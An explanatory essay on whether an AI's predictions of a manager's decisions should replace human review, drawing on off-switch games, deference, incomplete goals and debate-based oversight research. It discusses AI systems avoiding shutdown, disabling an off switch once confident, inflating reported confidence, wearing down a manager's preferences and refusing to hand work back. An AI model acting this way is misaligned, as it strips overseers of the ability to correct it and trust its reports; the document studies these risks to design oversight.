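*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each survey answer into the item mean, which is the average answer to that question, and the deviation, which is the person's answer minus that average. If accounts managers rate their willingness to pay early at 60 out of 100 on average, and one manager rates it at 40, that manager's deviation is −20. An AI that predicts 60 for everyone will score well if most managers answer near 60, even though its prediction contains no information about how this manager differs from the average.

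The researchers checked how much of the AI's accuracy came from predicting the average. One of their four datasets, Twin-2K-500, is especially useful because 2,058 people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The table gives the average accuracy of three ways to predict a person's answer, on a scale where 100 is an exact match.

| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, given the person's earlier survey record | 72.7 |
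| The average answer of other people | 75.6 |
| The person's own answer to the same question, from the other occasion | 81.6 |

The last row is retest accuracy, which researchers use as a practical ceiling. If a manager approves a borderline invoice today and refuses an identical one next month, no fixed prediction can be right both times. Relative to that ceiling, GPT-4.1-mini scored 89.0%, while the average answer of other people scored 92.6% without using any information about the person. The average answer beat the AI in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points.

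(Retest accuracy is not a strict limit. A person's earlier answer contains some chance variation too, so an AI that had their settled view exactly right could score higher.)

To measure how well the AI predicts individual differences, Ahn and colleagues looked only at the deviations. They estimated that 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations was stable from one occasion to the next, so a perfect predictor could explain that much. The AI's predictions explained 5.3%. Most of the stable variation was specific to the question. For example, a manager in the office who is relaxed about early payment might be strict about split invoices. The AI recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

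Longer descriptions of the person helped only a little. In related experiments, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variation in deviations with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Training two models further on human answers made them worse at the question-specific part. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger, so a company should test them rather than assume they have the same weakness.

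The AI did better when the person's record was probably more relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, its predictions of the question-specific part explained 13.4% of the variation in deviations, compared with 0.4% on the other questions. A simple statistical model trained on other people's answers to each question extracted almost three times as much useful information from the same records, so the AI had not used all the information available.

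Few published tests would reveal this problem. Ahn and colleagues found 52 studies that used AI predictions in place of human answers. Only six compared the predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none reported how well the average answer would have predicted them. A supplier that advertises "90% agreement with your managers" should be able to say how often a guess based on the average manager would have agreed with them.

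### Showing the AI or telling it

The manager could write a description of their preferences or let the AI see their past decisions. To compare these methods, Ellis and Huang had 267 people each make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices from the person's earlier ones, and another predicted them from the written instructions.

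| Information the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

With two earlier choices, the agent did as well as it did with the written instructions, but only if the choices came from the difficult questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. With two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, it reached only 68%. Likewise, the office would learn little about the manager from an invoice that anyone would pay, and more from the manager's last few borderline decisions.

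People seemed to have clear enough preferences but trouble describing them. When Claude wrote the instructions from each person's earlier choices, accuracy rose to 73%, which was not statistically different from the accuracy of using the choices themselves. People were also poor at judging which method represented them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

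Predictions based on people's choices were three percentage points more accurate than those based on their instructions, but this result comes from lotteries, which are very different from a payment queue. It also concerns people's own choices. A record of past approvals includes the manager's mistakes, which the AI may repeat. Past approvals also don't reliably reveal a rule such as "phone before using a new bank account", especially if the case rarely comes up. So the manager should still write down firm limits and use past decisions to show the AI how to handle borderline cases within them.

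For some requests, the written rule and the manager's habits will point to different choices. When Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information in such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A company that changes models may therefore unintentionally change which kind of information its agents tend to follow.

### What a prediction is worth in human decisions

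An accuracy score doesn't tell the manager how much work the AI has saved. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose converting it into an equivalent sample size, the number of real observations that an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as well as the AI:

equivalent sample size = the smallest N at which a model trained on N observations has an error no larger than the AI's.

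They gave GPT-4, an older model, short descriptions of people from a large American household survey and asked it to predict four facts about each person. For comparison, they trained two kinds of statistical model on samples of different sizes from the same survey. The ranges in the table give the results for the two kinds of model. These results are lower bounds at 95% confidence, so the true values could be higher.

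| Fact predicted | GPT-4's error | Equivalent observations, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 590–676 |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 41–59 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | 17–20 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 |

GPT-4 was right about smoking slightly more often than about home ownership. But a model would need data from at least 590 people to match its home ownership predictions, whereas for smoking the researchers could not show that GPT-4 beat a model trained on one person. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so even a crude model does well. Comparing error rates across questions therefore doesn't show where an AI's predictions are most useful.

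The invoice office can make the same conversion with its own records. An engineer trains a simple model on 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on of the manager's past decisions, until its error on other decisions falls to the AI's. If 30 decisions are enough, the AI supplies knowledge that the manager could provide in perhaps a morning, whereas 600 decisions would take the manager weeks. The number depends on the simple model chosen and the kind of decision, so the office needs separate figures for early payments and new bank accounts.

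### A test protocol

In an office, the obvious alternative to the AI is a deputy who has worked with the manager for years, but none of the comparisons above included one. Ahn and colleagues compared AI with the average answer and with people's own earlier answers. Ellis and Huang compared AI agents that had different information. The 320 people who estimated American norms were making predictions about strangers. A company that wants to know whether the AI predicts the manager's judgements better than the deputy does has to include the deputy in its own test.

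1. **Choose the target.** To test predictions of the manager's own choices, the office records what the manager decides with the usual information. To test predictions of considered judgement, it records what the manager decides after reading an auditor's summary of the full facts. The AI under test should have no part in writing that summary, since a slanted one could bring the manager's answer closer to the prediction.

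2. **Hold out fresh judgements.** The manager decides a new set of cases that the AI has not had in its records, and does so before seeing any prediction. The manager then decides the same cases again about a month later, which gives the retest accuracy. Most of the cases should be borderline, because a random day's work consists almost entirely of actions that nobody would stop. (The number of human labels that an audit needs is a separate calculation.)

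3. **Include new situations.** Good results on familiar cases may not carry over. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's agreement with people on basic moral cases was partly separate from its ability to track how their judgements shift when the context changes. Five models in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) gave broadly human-like verdicts about whistleblowers, but rated their motives as kinder and less hostile than people did. If the AI reaches the right answer by reading the situation differently, a small change in the facts could make it wrong. The office can take a case it has already used and change one thing, such as the supplier's country or who asked for the payment.

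4. **Ask about the action that the AI would take.** *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people rated the same division of money as less appropriate when a language model made it on somebody's behalf than when a person did. A manager who would happily offer a supplier a discount may not want an agent to offer it. The question should therefore be "may the agent do this?" and not "would you do this?"

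5. **Compare the AI with simple and human predictors.** The simple predictors should include always guessing "approve", the average answer of several managers if the company has them, and a small statistical model trained on the manager's past decisions. The deputy should predict the manager's answers from the same information as the AI, without conferring. Several colleagues should do so too if possible, since their average may beat any one of them. The AI should be the exact model that the company will run. When Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used models in place of people in an experiment on news headlines, GPT-5.2 responded to accuracy labels about as strongly as people did, while a small Llama model reacted far more strongly.

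6. **Report the worst cases as well as the average.** If an AI predicted "approve" for each of the office's 1,000 daily actions, it would agree with a fully informed manager 99% of the time and let through all ten harmful actions. The results should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, and give the money at stake in each.

The following invented results show why the last step matters. The manager has decided 200 requests, approving 160 and refusing 40.

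| Predictor | Correct | Refusals predicted as approvals | Approvals predicted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "approve" | 80% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 160 |
| Deputy | 85% | 10 of 40 | 20 of 160 |
| AI | 88% | 18 of 40 | 6 of 160 |
| The manager, a month later | 92% | 8 of 40 | 8 of 160 |

The AI is more accurate than the deputy, and its accuracy is fairly close to the manager's own consistency. But it would have approved 18 requests that the manager refused, while the deputy would have approved only 10. If a wrong refusal delays a payment by a day and a wrong approval sends money to a fraudster, the office is better off with the deputy's predictions. Even if the AI were more accurate and made fewer wrong approvals, whether the agents may act without asking would also depend on who is entitled to decide.

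The manager should read the AI's worst misses in full, starting with the most expensive, to see whether they have something in common. If eighteen wrong approvals all involve a new bank account, a rule that sends every new account to the manager would catch them, but it would not catch eighteen wrong approvals scattered across ordinary invoices.

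## Deciding what stays with the human when the AI predicts better

Suppose the invoice office runs that test and finds that the AI predicts what the manager would decide with the full facts better than the deputy does, and better than the manager's own hurried decisions do. The manager could then defer to the AI, letting its predictions settle every request, or the AI could defer to the manager, letting the manager's judgement settle them. The choice is partly a matter of arithmetic, which sometimes favours the AI. It also depends on mistakes that an accuracy score can't reveal, and on decisions that count only because a particular person made them.

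### What it is worth to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that is considering an action and has three options. It can act without asking, stop (which is worth 0), or defer by announcing the action and letting a human allow or block it. The AI aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about u, the action's worth to them. E denotes an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

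An AI that decides alone acts if the average value of the action is above zero and stops if it isn't. Deciding alone is therefore worth

max(E[u], 0).

A human who judges perfectly allows the action whenever u is positive and blocks it whenever u is negative. A bad action then yields 0 instead of a loss, so deferring is worth

E[max(u, 0)].

Deferring to a perfect judge can't be worse than deciding alone. The quantity max(u, 0) is never below u or 0, so its average is never below E[u] or 0. If the action has some chance of being good and some of being bad, deferring is strictly better, even if the AI is highly confident.

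For example, a subagent might propose paying an invoice early to get a discount. Paying early is worth +10 if the goods are fine and −40 if they turn out to be faulty, because the company has already given up its leverage. The table gives the average value of each way of deciding.

| Who decides | 0.9 chance that all is well | 0.99 chance that all is well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, by acting without asking | 5.0 | 9.5 |
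| A human who never errs | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| A human who errs 20% of the time | 6.4 | 7.84 |

The human who errs allows 80% of good payments and 20% of bad ones, so when a payment has a 0.9 chance of being good, asking them yields 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 6.4, which is 1.4 more than acting without asking. At a 0.99 chance, asking yields 1.66 less than acting, because the human still blocks a fifth of the good payments and there are hardly any bad ones left to catch. Asking and acting are equal at a chance of about 0.94. For a review to be worthwhile, the human must err less than 31% of the time at a 0.9 chance, and less than 4% of the time at 0.99. Including the value of the human's time, which these figures leave out, would make asking less attractive.

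A flat 20% error rate is crude, since people usually take more care over larger sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a formula in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Under that formula, a manager who wrongly blocks 20% of the +10 payments would let through only 0.4% of the −40 ones. Asking at 0.99 is then worth 7.92, still well below 9.5. The loss comes almost entirely from the manager refusing good payments.

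Larger potential losses can reverse the result. If a bad payment costs 400 instead of 40, acting on a 0.99 chance that the payment is good is worth 5.9, while asking the manager with the flat 20% error rate is worth 7.12. Whether to ask therefore depends on how often the human errs and how large the loss could be, as well as on the prediction's accuracy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

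### When the AI's estimate is wrong

All of this arithmetic uses the AI's own estimate of the chances. If the AI puts the chance at 0.99 and the truth is 0.9, it acts and gets 5.0 on average, when asking the manager would have brought 6.4, or 1.4 more. The AI can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, because by its own estimate the review would have lost 1.66. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective because it keeps asking.

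Somebody other than the agent therefore has to check its confidence. An auditor in the invoice office can collect the actions that the AI rated 99% likely to be fine and count how many the manager would have refused if they had known all the facts. Errors in the AI's reported confidence may also be deliberate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes agents that inflate the confidence they report to a user who is deciding whether to delegate.

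Even an AI with good estimates may not defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, who can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking it outright is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain so small that a 1.3% chance of mishearing Alice's answer is enough to make asking the worse choice. Neth adds that an agent designed to give special weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. But Neth concedes that today's language models have no design feature that obviously corresponds to a rule such as "maximise expected value". This kind of analysis is therefore more useful for working out when a review is worthwhile than for predicting whether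 an orchestrator will ask for one.

A review can also fail because the human lacks information the AI has. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses whether to proceed or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust it or look more closely. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds facts that only the AI knows. In one example, a warehouse robot has detected a broken shelf bracket that the floor operator can't see. Fetching an item at speed would probably topple the stack, and has an average value of −840. From experience, the operator estimates a 30% chance of a hazard and values a safe retrieval at 430, which makes the retrieval worth +49 on average. The operator would approve it if asked, so asking wouldn't change the outcome, and the robot goes ahead and topples the stack.

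If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator knows from the request alone to stop the retrieval. When an invoice subagent asks about everything, the manager can't tell from a request alone that something is wrong. The subagent should state what it found, for instance that the bank account differs from the one on the supplier's last twelve invoices.

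### When acting on inferred wishes beats obeying

People also give orders that don't serve their own ends. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and either follows it or does something else. The robot knows the features of each available action, such as a payment's size, date and discount, but not how much the human cares about each one, which it estimates from the orders it has received so far. The paper compares the value this robot earns with the value earned by a robot that always obeys.

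If the human sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot does better by acting on its best estimate of the human's preferences than by obeying. The gain comes only from the orders it disobeys, since when it follows an order it does as well as an obedient robot would. Worse orders increase the eventual gain but slow the robot's learning, because they are weaker evidence of what the human wants. If the human never errs, the best policy is to obey.

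The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features made the safer mistake of obeying more than it needed to, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

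Suppose the office's AI models the manager's preferences using only price and date. The manager orders an early payment to a small supplier, with no discount, because the supplier is short of cash. The model doesn't account for the supplier's finances, so the order looks like a mistake. An AI that overrules apparent mistakes would overrule the manager when the manager knows something the model leaves out.

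Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks after each one whether it makes sense under some set of weights. If many don't, the robot's model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and no worse when none were. The office could do the same by having the AI record its prediction, follow the manager's order anyway, and list the orders its model can't explain. The manager should read that list before giving the AI any power to overrule.

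### An AI with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an AI's deference depends on both where it can get information and how good its estimates are.

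As the AI learns, its reason to ask a human shrinks towards nothing, which the article *updated deference*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the problem of fully updated deference. In the payment example, a perfect human's review is worth 40 times the chance of a bad outcome, so it is worth 4 when that chance is 0.1, 0.4 when it is 0.01 and 0.04 when it is 0.001. The AI may remain uncertain about things that no observation could settle, but then it averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed goal. A sufficiently capable AI might also foresee that it will eventually stop needing people, and avoid shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later.

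An AI that stops deferring once it is confident about what people want does no harm if it is right, but it will also stop deferring if it is confidently wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and which needs people only until they tell it the colour.

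The same post reports Stuart Russell's objection to this argument. Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", says that getting an AI to learn human values is far easier than writing them down. He also argues that an AI would still let people switch it off if it started with broad uncertainty and narrowed it gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that a rule for learning preferences does not help with shutdown if it learns the wrong ones.

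The disagreement depends largely on whether the AI's hypotheses about what people want include the correct one. If they do, more evidence should bring the AI closer to what people want, and its growing confidence is justified. If they don't, Milli and colleagues' result applies, and the AI becomes less obedient without good reason. Nobody can yet confirm that a model's hypotheses cover everything a person cares about, so uncertainty alone is a weak basis for the AI's deference.

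*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests a reason for agents to obey that doesn't weaken as their predictions improve. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying an explicit request and defying it, even if the consequences are the same. But this depends on training having instilled the right concern, so the office should keep the control that cuts the agents off from the bank.

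### Why goals need repeated updates

A written goal always leaves something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both must turn their intentions into terms someone can carry out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a capable agent pursues an incomplete goal for a long time.

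In this model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another. The agent has no reason to protect the attributes outside its goal, so it takes resources from them as long as doing so brings any gain toward that goal.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement, the agent does best by raising those two to about 7.1 each and letting the others fall to zero. Its score on that goal rises from 10 to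 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

In that example the damage stops at zero, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions it can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the goal leaves out must be able to fall very low. The result then holds for every fixed goal that leaves something out, however well the designers choose what to include.

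Repeated human updates can prevent this. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either stops the agent, keeps its goal or gives it a new one. The goal should mention the attributes that matter most to the person at that moment, given what must be given up to improve them. Trade-offs in favour of those attributes are worth making for a short while, and the person updates the goal again before that changes.

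The guarantee has three conditions. The agent must not waste resources, which rules out sacrificing a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another. It must not interfere with the person's ability to change the goal. And the world must not change much between updates. The amount of change is speed multiplied by time, so if the invoice agents start working ten times as fast, the manager has to revisit their goal ten times as often for the same protection. At 1,000 actions a day, the agents may take 20,000 actions between monthly reviews. If their goal mentions the backlog but not suppliers' goodwill, a lot of goodwill could be lost before the next review.

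Under this argument, a person needs to notice what the goal has left out and still be able to change the goal. The manager doesn't have to predict better than the AI or approve individual payments.

### Arguments for keeping people in charge

People's values change, and an AI's record of them can be out of date. A manager who tolerated late fees last year may stop tolerating them after a bad audit. That is a good reason to ask the manager regularly, but not about every payment, and an AI could predict some of these changes too. Changes that the AI itself causes are harder to deal with. Neth notes that a proposal may alter the preferences of the person who receives it, which could give an agent an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. If agents send the manager forty well-argued requests for early payment every week, the manager may slowly come to accept them, and the AI's predictions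 will appear to have been right. The office would need an occasional opinion from someone who hasn't been reading the requests.

The AI's predictions also depend on judgements that people have already made. If the AI settles every early payment for a year, that year's records contain only its decisions, and a new model trained on them would learn to predict the AI's decisions instead of the manager's. The manager can prevent this by continuing to decide a random share of cases without seeing the predictions, while still leaving most decisions to the AI.

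A stronger objection is that agents can search for whatever scores best. Suppose an agent drafts 100 equally good settlement offers, and a predictor scores how strongly the manager would approve of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The highest-scoring offer will, on average, look about 2.5 points better than it is, because picking the highest score means picking the largest error. A predictor that does well on ordinary cases can therefore do badly on the cases that agents use it to select. Human reviewers have a similar weakness, since agents can also search for the proposal a manager is most likely to approve without careful review. The objection therefore supports denying agents access to the predictor that checks their proposals, and testing it on the proposals they actually choose, but not trusting people over predictors in general.

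Predicting a person's decision accurately doesn't provide consent or accountability. If a supplier disputes a contract, the company has to show that somebody with authority agreed to it, and it can't do that with a 97% probability that the manager would have agreed. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, applies a related idea to personal life. It favours assistants that hand important decisions back to the user, such as whether to quit a job, on the grounds that people should be the source of their own actions.

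Many people seem to want AI to do much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than health and professional ones, and in their written answers they often favoured this division. The survey suggests that people distinguish between having work done for them and having matters decided for them. However, participants were reacting to described scenarios, and wanting authority doesn't prove that they would use it well.

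The need for consent keeps fewer decisions with people than it may appear to, because they can consent in advance. A manager who writes "take any discount above 1% on undisputed invoices" has consented to payments they will never see. The manager can answer for that rule and for checking how it works, but cannot honestly claim to have examined each of 1,000 actions. Only the manager can grant, change or withdraw such permissions, and the manager must still approve commitments that are too unusual for a general rule.

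### Are people right about their own values by definition?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that human values are one subject on which people are by definition more accurate than AI. They mean that nothing counts as a human value unless people hold it, and that an action no human would endorse, even under the best conditions, can't be in line with human values. They don't claim that people describe their values well or apply them consistently.

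A commenter on their post replied that this works only for easy questions. People give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection, perhaps even in favour of an AI's. The commenter also argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, which a capable AI could predict. If the prediction is accurate, the AI can use it as feedback and the committee needn't meet. Real committees can also be manipulated, which a predicted one might avoid.

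Bridgers and colleagues reply that someone has to compare the AI's prediction with what people actually conclude to know whether it is accurate. They accept that human input could be reduced once such a comparison goes well, but they would keep some because values change and systems drift. They also warn that a capable AI might behave differently after training.

The commenter is right that a person's first answer can be wrong, which is why the standard in the invoice office is what the manager would endorse with the full facts. Bridgers and colleagues are right that testing a prediction of human judgement requires human judgement. But people can provide that test without making every decision, just as they can use a calibrated thermometer without checking each reading against a reference temperature. The definitional argument supports a permanent role for people in checking the AI, but doesn't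 by itself give them the final say over every payment.

### The case for making human control temporary

Some people accept human control of AI for now but not permanently. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten describes two goals for AI design: a system that people can correct, and one so good that nobody would want to correct it. On this view, the first is a stage on the way to the second.

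Unnecessary reviews can harm people. In the example above, each review at a 0.99 chance loses 1.66, and some of that loss may fall on a supplier whose valid invoice a tired manager refused. The manager's authority is hard to offer that supplier as a justification for the mistake. Reviewers may also have little to add. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Most of the arguments for human authority also support regular human input, which is much less than a final say over everything. In the longer term, if AI systems came to have interests of their own, keeping them under human command forever could wrong them, even if it was the right precaution at the start.

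It is hard to decide when to hand work over to the AI. Somebody has to judge that the AI is ready, using evidence that the AI hasn't shaped. Handing over too early can also do more harm than waiting too long. A company that waits an extra year loses a year of savings, but one that hands over too early may find that the people who could take the work back have left or forgotten how to do it. In the worst case, the AI has stopped deferring to humans and won't give the work back.

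For small, reversible decisions, that imbalance nearly disappears, and the temporary view is right. If the AI's predictions about early payments pass the tests, the manager should stop approving each payment, and start again if the results get worse. But if people mistakenly hand over decisions about the agents' goals, or about who may stop them, they also lose the means of correcting the mistake, so no accuracy score for payments can justify handing those decisions over.

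The two views differ most over consent. If human authority matters only because it improves results, it should end when it stops improving them. But a contract is the company's commitment partly because someone entitled to make it did. An AI's better predictions don't change that, although the person may choose to delegate the power. This seems a good reason to keep human authority over contracts and legal claims indefinitely, but it doesn't apply to the order in which the office pays its invoices.

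### A rule for sorting decisions

The manager can sort decisions by asking four questions about each kind.

1. Does it need somebody's consent, or somebody who can answer for it personally?
2. Would it change the agents' goals, their powers or the checks on them?
3. Could it do serious harm that nobody can undo?
4. If it went wrong, would anyone find out without looking for the mistake?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, the human keeps the decision. Otherwise, the AI may make it, provided its predictions have passed the tests for that kind of case. The answer to the last question then determines whether anyone needs to audit the results.

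| Who settles it | Kind of decision | In the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, by prediction | Familiar, cheap to reverse, and mistakes come to light on their own | How to word a reminder; which of two due invoices to pay first |
| The AI, subject to audit | Familiar and reversible, but mistakes can stay hidden | Whether to take a discount; whether to accept a small price difference |
| The human, whatever the accuracy | Needs consent or a person to answer for it; changes goals, powers or checks; or risks serious, permanent harm | Signing a contract; dropping a claim; raising a payment limit; sending a large sum to a new account |

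A supplier who is paid late will usually complain, but one who is overpaid may keep quiet. So two decisions with the same accuracy and the same sum at stake can belong in different rows.

Decisions that risk permanent harm belong with the human because an unnoticed error in the AI's confidence becomes so expensive. If a bad payment again costs 400, an AI that puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.999 would calculate that asking isn't worthwhile. If the true chance is 0.9, acting loses 31 on average, while asking even the manager who errs 20% of the time loses 0.8. Skipping the review therefore loses an average of 30.2, compared with 1.4 when the possible loss was 40. This reason is weaker than the need for consent, because in principle enough evidence about the AI's confidence could overcome it. For rare and very large losses, an ordinary company is unlikely to collect that much evidence.

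A manager who keeps a decision can still see the AI's prediction, for example by deciding first and then looking at it. If the prediction differs from the manager's decision, that is a good reason to check the facts again.

The manager should decide in advance which decisions stay with a human and write this into the rules that software outside the agents enforces. The limits have to apply to totals as well as single actions, or ten subagents could each pay a new supplier an amount small enough to escape review.

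## Using AI reviewers between the human and the agents

Even after the manager hands routine decisions to the agents, somebody has to look for the ten harmful actions among the day's 1,000. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 1,000 first, flags 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The manager then receives about 58 actions a day, eight of them harmful, and can spend eight minutes on each instead of under half a minute. But the other two harmful actions go ahead without the manager seeing them.

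Some work is also too hard for a person to judge directly, however much time they have. A contract can run to hundreds of pages, and companies and governments have lost millions of dollars to misplaced commas. Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI, usually with help from other AIs.

### From assisted humans to AI feedback

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed one such method, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the new assistant to answer harder questions.

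*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes a similar method based on ratings, called recursive reward modelling. A reward model is an AI trained to predict how people would rate a piece of work. Agents trained with one reward model help people rate harder work, and developers use those ratings to train the next reward model. In both methods, people judge only work they can evaluate with help, but mistakes in an early round can carry over into later ones.

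In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used AI to do much of the rating itself. Their model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of written principles. A model then used such principles to choose the better of two answers, and the researchers trained on those choices. In that first version, AI feedback replaced human ratings of harmlessness, while people still rated helpfulness. People also wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and compared the finished models. This method needs much less human input, but each piece of it affects more of the result. A badly worded principle can distort every comparison that relies on it, just as a badly worded rule from the manager can mislead an AI reviewer about every payment.

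### Reducing a long argument to one question

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may only have to settle the last point they disagree on.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of shared code. When the first cites the library's documentation, the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding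 the whole program. In the invoice office, an argument about a year of a builder's invoices might depend on whether anyone signed a particular delivery note.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the number of human judgements needed can stay constant as the work gets longer. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of its work, a second AI points to a step it says is wrong, and a judge checks only that step.

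Another version allows for human judges who don't always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose the AIs are reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and have to leave out studies with clear flaws. The first AI says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would call a particular study flawed. If the second AI disputes this, several people judge the study, and the first AI wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

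In this version, the number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer depends on the individual human answers. If the probabilities of the individual answers change by at most d, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × d. Although the number of judgements is constant for a given K, the formula in the published protocol requires millions of judgements of the disputed step even when K = 1. An ordinary survey needs only about 100 people to estimate a share to within ten percentage points, so a practical version would have to use a much rougher check.

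The proof also assumes that the work can be split into steps that a patient person could check. It assumes that people are right about those steps, or at least right often enough for their answers to favour the correct judgement, and that the debating AIs predict people's answers accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some steps. Their count of human judgements applies to training. Once the model is in use, the protocol consults no human, and the first AI's answer stands unless the second objects.

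Judges also have to find the disputed step in the record. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of the record a judge must read. For a computation made of s logic gates, which are its smallest steps, the answer is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a computation with about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it. The result shows how much work a precise objection saves, although nobody reviews invoices bit by bit. "Line 14 charges for a delivery we refused" is far more useful to the manager than "this invoice looks wrong".

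Some arguments break down into parts that neither AI in a debate can check. An honest debater may know that there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it, which leaves the judge with no small question to settle. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments. Writing out every step avoids it, but requires an explanation that answers every plausible objection in advance.

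The prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 is a less demanding way around the problem. The second AI estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the first has to show that one of those estimates is too high or too low. If neither can find a mistake in the other's position, the second AI wins and the argument is rejected. This rule also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change with a small shift in the estimates. For payments, rejecting a correct argument usually costs less than accepting a wrong one.

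### When the reviewer is less capable than the agents

A judge can settle a debate only if they can tell a good argument from a bad one, which may get harder as AI models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If the gap is the opponent's score minus the overseer's, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

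With no gap, the overseer wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points, it wins one time in eleven, or 9.1%.

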